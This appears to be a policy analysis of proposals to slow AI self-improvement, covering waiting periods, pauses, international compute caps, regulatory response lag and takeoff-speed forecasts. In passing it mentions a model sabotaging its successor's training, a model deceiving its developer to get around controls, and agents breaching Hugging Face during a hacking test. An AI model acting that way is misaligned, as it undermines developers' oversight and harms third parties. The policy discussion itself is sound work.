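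The effect of a limit on computing power is less clear. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of task AI can complete. But the model assumes that companies find better algorithms by running experiments that need computing power, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI systems could find much better algorithms using the chips companies already own, a limit on new chips would come too late to stop AI from improving AI. So would a broad ban on new data centres, which Fist, Khan and colleagues fear a political backlash might produce (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

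### The arithmetic of a waiting period

A waiting period restricts the use of AI for research without forbidding it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

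Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend the wait substantially. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Suppose a company needs *g* days to build each generation of AI and must then wait *w* days before using it to build the next. A full cycle takes *g* + *w* days, so the pace falls to *g*/(*g* + *w*) of what it was. The table sets the legal wait, *w*, at 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

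| Time to build a generation | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 62% |
| 30 days | 68% | 29% |

The wait has more effect as research speeds up. Without a wait, a company that cut its building time from 120 days to 30 would progress four times as fast. With a 75-day wait, its cycle would shorten only from 195 days to 105, so it would progress less than twice as fast. However quickly it worked, it could complete at most about five generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

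The formula unrealistically assumes that all work stops during the wait. Companies overlap their projects and could continue the research with older models. Suppose they worked at half speed during a 75-day wait. A company that needed 120 days per generation would then keep 76 per cent of its former pace, instead of 62 per cent. One that needed 30 days could finish the next generation in 60 days, before the law allowed it to use the latest model.

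The formula also treats every generation as an equal step, but a company could make fewer, larger improvements. Or it might update a model many times and argue that no single update was big enough to start a new wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every small improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in place throughout the takeoff, the two delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's forecasts of how AI will develop.

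The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. By the simple formula, a company that had been building a new generation of models every 30 days would slow to about 10 per cent of its former pace. The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging research could interfere with its successor's training.

### The exemption for safety work

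Anthropic can use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, and Amodei's proposed law would make similar, narrow exceptions. These exceptions make sense because a company may need the model's help to find security flaws or test safeguards. But this research can also help AI improve AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful for AI research.

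The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate them because the companies know much more about the work than they do. In Anthropic's experiment, the company itself decides which work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone checks whether the company keeps to the 14 days, or publishes a record of which jobs used the new model. Evaluators inside the company might catch a breach, but they would need access to those records and permission to report what they found.

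The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that labeled work on making its models more capable as safety research would then pay for the work and give its competitors the benefits. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

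### Other proposals for American law

Amodei's proposed law would cover more than public release. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without safeguards to match.

A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A model that was rapidly improving its successor might pose no such risk.

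OpenAI has proposed raising the limit on AI capabilities in stages. Before moving up a stage, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of that next stage. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what part the government would play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how companies use their computing power. As a temporary measure, the government could require them to use all of it to serve customers, which would prevent frontier training. Human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might prepare training data in advance. In the longer term, companies might have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Auditors would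 need extensive access to confirm the figures, but they would not have to judge whether a model was dangerous.

### How much time does a pause gain?

A pause delays progress by less than its full length if other work continues. UA.News reports that Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some, but by no means all, of the delay from Anthropic's postponed pretraining. If continued research makes up half of a six-week pause, the net delay is three weeks.

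Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as if other research made up for about 94 per cent of the lost time. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait could cause a longer total delay than this single pause because the wait would recur with every generation.

Progress might also speed up after a pause. Researchers call this potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limiting computing power for training leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can largely catch up with where it would otherwise have been.

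Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year, but the government forbids it to train larger models for two years. If the company keeps buying chips at the same pace to serve its customers, it will have four times as much computing power when the ban ends. It could then attempt a much larger training run almost at once, and it might also have two years of new ideas to try. But if it bought fewer chips because it could not use them for training, it would have less computing power to catch up with.

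The AI Futures Project worries that chips accumulated during a long international agreement could be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that begins and ends too early could leave the same amount of time, or even less, for the period when extra time would be most valuable. It favors adjustable limits, such as a gradually rising cap or a variable-rate tax.

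Supporters of a pause can reply that it should also cover chip production and research into better algorithms, and that governments should not lift it until they know how to continue safely. Companies would then have fewer new chips and better algorithms to use when the pause ended, but the halt would have to be much broader. Governments could also relax the limits gradually, so that companies could not use all their accumulated computing power at once.

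A pause could still help even if the company later caught up. In the two-year example, if the company returned fully to its original schedule, people would still have two more years to prepare while AI was less capable, but they would then have less time to adjust to each new advance. The pause would therefore be most useful if researchers used those years to solve safety problems that they could not solve as quickly during the catch-up. There was a similar rush of nuclear tests after the testing moratorium.

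### A slower pace or an immediate pause?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both support waiting periods, but they disagree about whether to stop AI research first.

Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states. He also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used the time to improve alignment.

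The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland argues this would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group's position seems to have hardened. When it published its proposals, about a week after the July petition by AI company employees, some members thought aggressive restrictions at that point would be neutral or only slightly beneficial.

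The disagreement depends partly on how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk puts China six or seven months behind, and thinks the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China could not learn from American progress. If either estimate is right, the United States could pause alone for several months without losing its lead, but not for many years.

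The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants companies to pause research into better algorithms for frontier models until their security and alignment are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He thinks going ahead as fast as possible has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

Amodei is less opposed to international limits than to an American pause. In September he proposed an international speed limit on self-improvement and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he considered such a limit barely possible. In June Anthropic had supported a pause if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same terms, according to Fortune (2026).

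### When could an international limit end?

Finke considers an agreement in which China and NATO members cap the computing power used to train any AI model, and raise the cap gradually as certain conditions are met. Earlier treaties on weapons and the environment offer little guidance on what those conditions should be. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified what had to be achieved before the whole treaty could end, though most explained how a single country could leave.

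Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre so far. This would give the others some time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

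Finke rates several possible conditions by how accurately they would show that the danger had fallen, how easily governments could verify them, and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Low |
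| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |

A fixed end date is simple, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the agreement to end could also spend the final months preparing to speed up. Progress in safety would be a more accurate test, though governments would first have to agree on what counted as enough. Finke suggests they might ask a council of experts, but notes that a government could disagree with it about which dangers mattered most.

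If an AI disaster led to a halt, several years without incidents would be only weak evidence that it was safe to resume, in Finke's view. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents deliberately, and investigators might struggle to tell whether an AI system or its user was responsible. More importantly, a lack of harm from models below the cap doesn't show that more capable ones would be safe. An agreement that kept companies from building models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could prevent similar incidents for years, even if nobody had learned how to make such models safe.

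## Could binding restrictions arrive before an intelligence explosion?

A halt that covered all the right activities could still fail if it took effect too late. American officials grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, but the nuclear powers took more than nine years after Castle Bravo to agree to stop testing in the atmosphere. Some researchers think an intelligence explosion could be over within a year of starting, which would leave time for a response as fast as the grounding but not for one as slow as the test ban.

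### The five parts of response lag

Response lag, the time from an incident to the day a binding restriction takes effect, has five parts:

- Detection: someone who can act, or alert others, learns what happened.
- Attribution: investigators establish that AI was responsible, or enough people come to believe it.
- Agenda: officials take up the problem and start to consider restrictions.
- Enactment: they issue an order or pass a law.
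- Enforcement: the rule takes effect and someone can make companies obey it.

A restriction arrives in time only if

detection + attribution + agenda + enactment + enforcement < time left,

where the time left runs from the incident to the point after which a restriction no longer matters. That point is hard to identify. The AI Futures Project has a similar difficulty in deciding when an AI takeover becomes irreversible. It might be the day a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or the day the US government can no longer shut down AI companies. Waiting for something more obvious, such as a billion deaths, would be useless, because governments might have lost the power to intervene long before.

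California's law on companion chatbots shows how the delays add up. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Few people outside his family knew of the chatbot's possible role until his mother sued the company about eight months later. A California state senator introduced a bill about three months after that. By the time the governor signed it in October 2025, another family had sued OpenAI over their son's death. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, 22 months after the Florida boy's death, and more than a third of that time had passed before the case was widely known.

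### How long earlier responses took

| Case | Starting point | Restriction | Legal basis | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | US grounding | Existing power | 135 days |
| US drug law of 1938 | FDA learns of the deaths, October 1937 | Safety review before sale | New law | About 8 months |
| US drug law of 1962 | Thalidomide reaches the American press, July 1962 | Proof that drugs work, controls on experiments | New law | About 3 months |
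| US drilling moratorium | Explosion, April 2010 | Ban on deepwater drilling | Existing power | 40 days |
| Partial Test Ban | Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Ban on tests outside the ground | New treaty | 9 years 7 months |
| Companion chatbots | Boy's death, February 2024 | California's safety rules | New law | 22 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | Grok images, late December 2025 | EU ban | New law | About 11 months |

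The last row concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked it to undress people in photographs, and at the peak it produced about 6,700 such images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to figures cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The EU's ban on using AI to make such intimate images has applied since December 2, 2026.

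These figures depend heavily on the starting point. People have used AI to make fake pornography of celebrities since 2017, and Europe took nine years if the count starts then. Thalidomide's German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, almost eight months before the American press took up the story.

Three of the new laws passed fairly quickly, partly because legislators already had a suitable bill. Congress was considering drug bills before the poisonings of 1937, and again before it heard about thalidomide. The European Commission had proposed changes to the EU's AI law in November 2025, mainly to simplify it, and legislators added the deepfake ban to that proposal. A law would probably take longer if no relevant bill were under discussion when a disaster happened.

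Officials who already have the necessary power can act in days or weeks, whereas a new law usually takes months or years. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, almost eleven months before the EU's ban applied. The Commerce Department also used existing export-control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models. But officials don't always use the powers they have. The FAA, for example, didn't ground the MAX after its first crash. An order is also easier to overturn than a law, as happened when the drilling companies won their injunction.

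Neither of the AI laws in the table restricts the development of more capable models. California requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The EU bans one use of image generators. Both laws show how quickly legislators can respond to harm from AI, but a law against AI self-improvement would face richer opponents and be harder to draft.

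### How fast could takeoff be?

The most detailed estimates of takeoff speed start from the day when AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI software. Davidson and Houlden model what would follow in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. According to a summary of the paper, there is about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

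The result depends on four assumptions: how much the new AI researchers speed up the work at first, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel. For example, if software were already close to its limits, even very fast progress would soon end. The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the exact numbers.

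Explosive growth could also take years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the wider economy in its model, where higher output funds more research. In its simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. Every response in the table except the test ban took less than six years, although dangerous AI systems could appear well before that period ends.

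The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. At that rate, coding would be fully automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. But they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which would push these dates back unless AI sped up the research enough to compensate.

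By November the group expected faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed.

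The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast can help estimate how much time a backlash would have, but it isn't evidence that no backlash will happen.

Others find the new dates too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher appeared by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

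### Is AI already speeding itself up enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They multiply three numbers:

1. How much algorithms improve as research effort grows. The economists put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
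2. How much research effort grows, in effect, as AI becomes more capable. This is the number they know least about.
3. How much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. They estimate this at about 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself only if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1. Since the first is 6.5, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

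The economists estimate that each point has raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Anthropic's leading model gained 16 points in a period that began when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. By 2026 the company's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, the increase per point was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, so the true increase per point may be lower, but they also think it is rising.

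This is evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but not strong evidence that one is far away. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can work twice as fast with AI even if each new model adds too little to keep the acceleration going.

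### How much could AI improve before a law took effect?

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put its doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, and that the best model at the time of an incident can complete eight-hour tasks. If a law took nine months to pass, the best model by then could complete 38-hour tasks. If it took twenty-four months, the best model could complete 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work. If an order took only 40 days, as the drilling moratorium did, task length would grow by about a quarter, to ten hours.

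Growth would be even faster in an intelligence explosion, because the doubling time would shrink. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the measure would grow more than 400-fold in twenty-four months.

The time horizon is only a rough stand-in for the capabilities a law would need to control. An AI system that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous, or 64 times as good at AI research. The same progress also looks different on other scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 161 in August 2026 and was rising by about 15 points a year. Two more years at that rate would take it to 191, an increase of less than a fifth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year, which would make it a hundred times as large after the same two years.

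The tests behind the time horizon also use tasks that a computer can easily mark as passed or failed, while success in real work is often less clear-cut. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses its own models. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks the models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggested.

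METR's own researchers have doubts about forecasting from the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one assumption, about whether the time horizon's growth is speeding up, could move the AI Futures Project's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. If the later date is right, even a response as slow as the test ban could come in time.

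### What could make the response faster?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach was detected and attributed within ten days, but almost five months later Congress still had not passed a law in response. Faster reporting could have saved a few days, but if officials had already had the power to respond, that might have saved many months.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow AI development now and could set up the rules quickly, though some of the project's proposals might need approval from Congress. Creating an agency with the power to compel audits might also need a new law. Officials could prepare by choosing auditors, agreeing on what they may see and testing the rules on a small scale. The AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency power of this kind if passed.

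Fist and Khan, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, want the government to define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. They think this could make compromise easier, because someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a given level loses little by agreeing to restrictions that apply only from that level.

If a restriction takes effect at a certain level of capability, someone still has to determine that AI has reached that level. The AI Futures Project warns that AI might already have passed a more dangerous point by the time everyone agreed that it had fully automated coding.

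Laws that require companies to report incidents can shorten the time it takes to detect them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

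However, the EU's definition covers only harm that has already happened. California also requires a report if a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and New York has adopted the same definition. That definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers an incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt and the agents were taking a hacking test.

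Agreeing in advance on which incidents trigger escalation could shorten the next two stages, because officials would not have to debate whether an incident deserved attention. Governments already do this for disease. World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Gomez and colleagues propose similar triggers for when an AI system helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model, or a developer loses control of one.

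They tested their full set of criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, the sort of near miss that a warning system should probably record.

The criteria handled accumulating harm better than existing laws did. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A regulator who looked at each conversation separately might never see a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents with the same cause and have regulators respond to an abnormal rise in the rate of continuous harm. Such a rule might have drawn attention to companion chatbots before a grieving parent sued.

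But escalation only alerts officials to a problem. A restriction that took effect automatically once a trigger was confirmed would shorten the whole response much more, and the reporting laws in Europe, California and New York don't provide for one.

### What could make it slower?

Incidents inside AI companies may stay hidden. Fist and Khan note that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so a dangerous fault could first appear where no customer or regulator would see it. The company might also miss the warning signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

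Automatic monitoring helps detect incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of them. The evidence may also be divided between the developer, the cloud provider and the company that built a product on the model. Aviation and other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but the AI industry has no widely used system for this.

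Disputes about blame could take even longer. Gomez and colleagues found that in cases of psychological harm, it was impossible to tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI. A company can use that uncertainty as a defense in court, and reluctant legislators can use it as a reason to wait. An AI-assisted pandemic could raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

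Enforcement could also take time after a law passed. Auditors would need access to company records and enough training to recognise forbidden research, and a company could challenge the law in court. During a fast takeoff, a delay of a few months in enforcing the law could matter as much as the delay in passing it.

### Would a slow takeoff help?

Suppose one incident happens during a takeoff lasting N months and is equally likely to happen at any moment. The probability that a response taking L months arrives before the takeoff ends is (N − L)/N, or zero if L is longer than N. For L, the table uses the lags of the drilling moratorium, the 1938 drug law and California's chatbot law. The AI Futures Project has used an 18-month takeoff as an illustration.

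| Length of takeoff | 40-day response | 8-month response | 22-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 months | 93% | 56% | 0% |
| 5 years | 98% | 87% | 63% |

In a six-month takeoff, only powers that already existed would help. In a five-year takeoff, even a slow legislature would have a reasonable chance of acting in time. These figures overstate the chance of success, because a restriction that took effect on the last day would achieve nothing. They also leave out incidents before the takeoff begins, which would give governments longer to respond.

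A slow takeoff would probably also depend more on new data centres, which people can block without waiting for Congress. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's finding that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

But while a slow takeoff would give legislators more time to pass a law, it would also give public anger more time to fade, which would reduce the pressure on them to act. Suppose that four shocking incidents happen at even intervals during the takeoff and that public attention to each one halves every eight weeks. If the takeoff lasted one year, nearly a third of the attention from each incident would remain when the next one happened. If it lasted four years, only about 1 per cent would remain.

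A slow takeoff would give governments more time to impose restrictions than a fast one, but the restrictions would be harder to keep. Companies would have more time to organise against them, and more people would come to depend on AI. If a law did pass, it would have to survive longer, and opponents could cite each year without a disaster as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated, as biologists did when recombinant DNA caused no epidemic.
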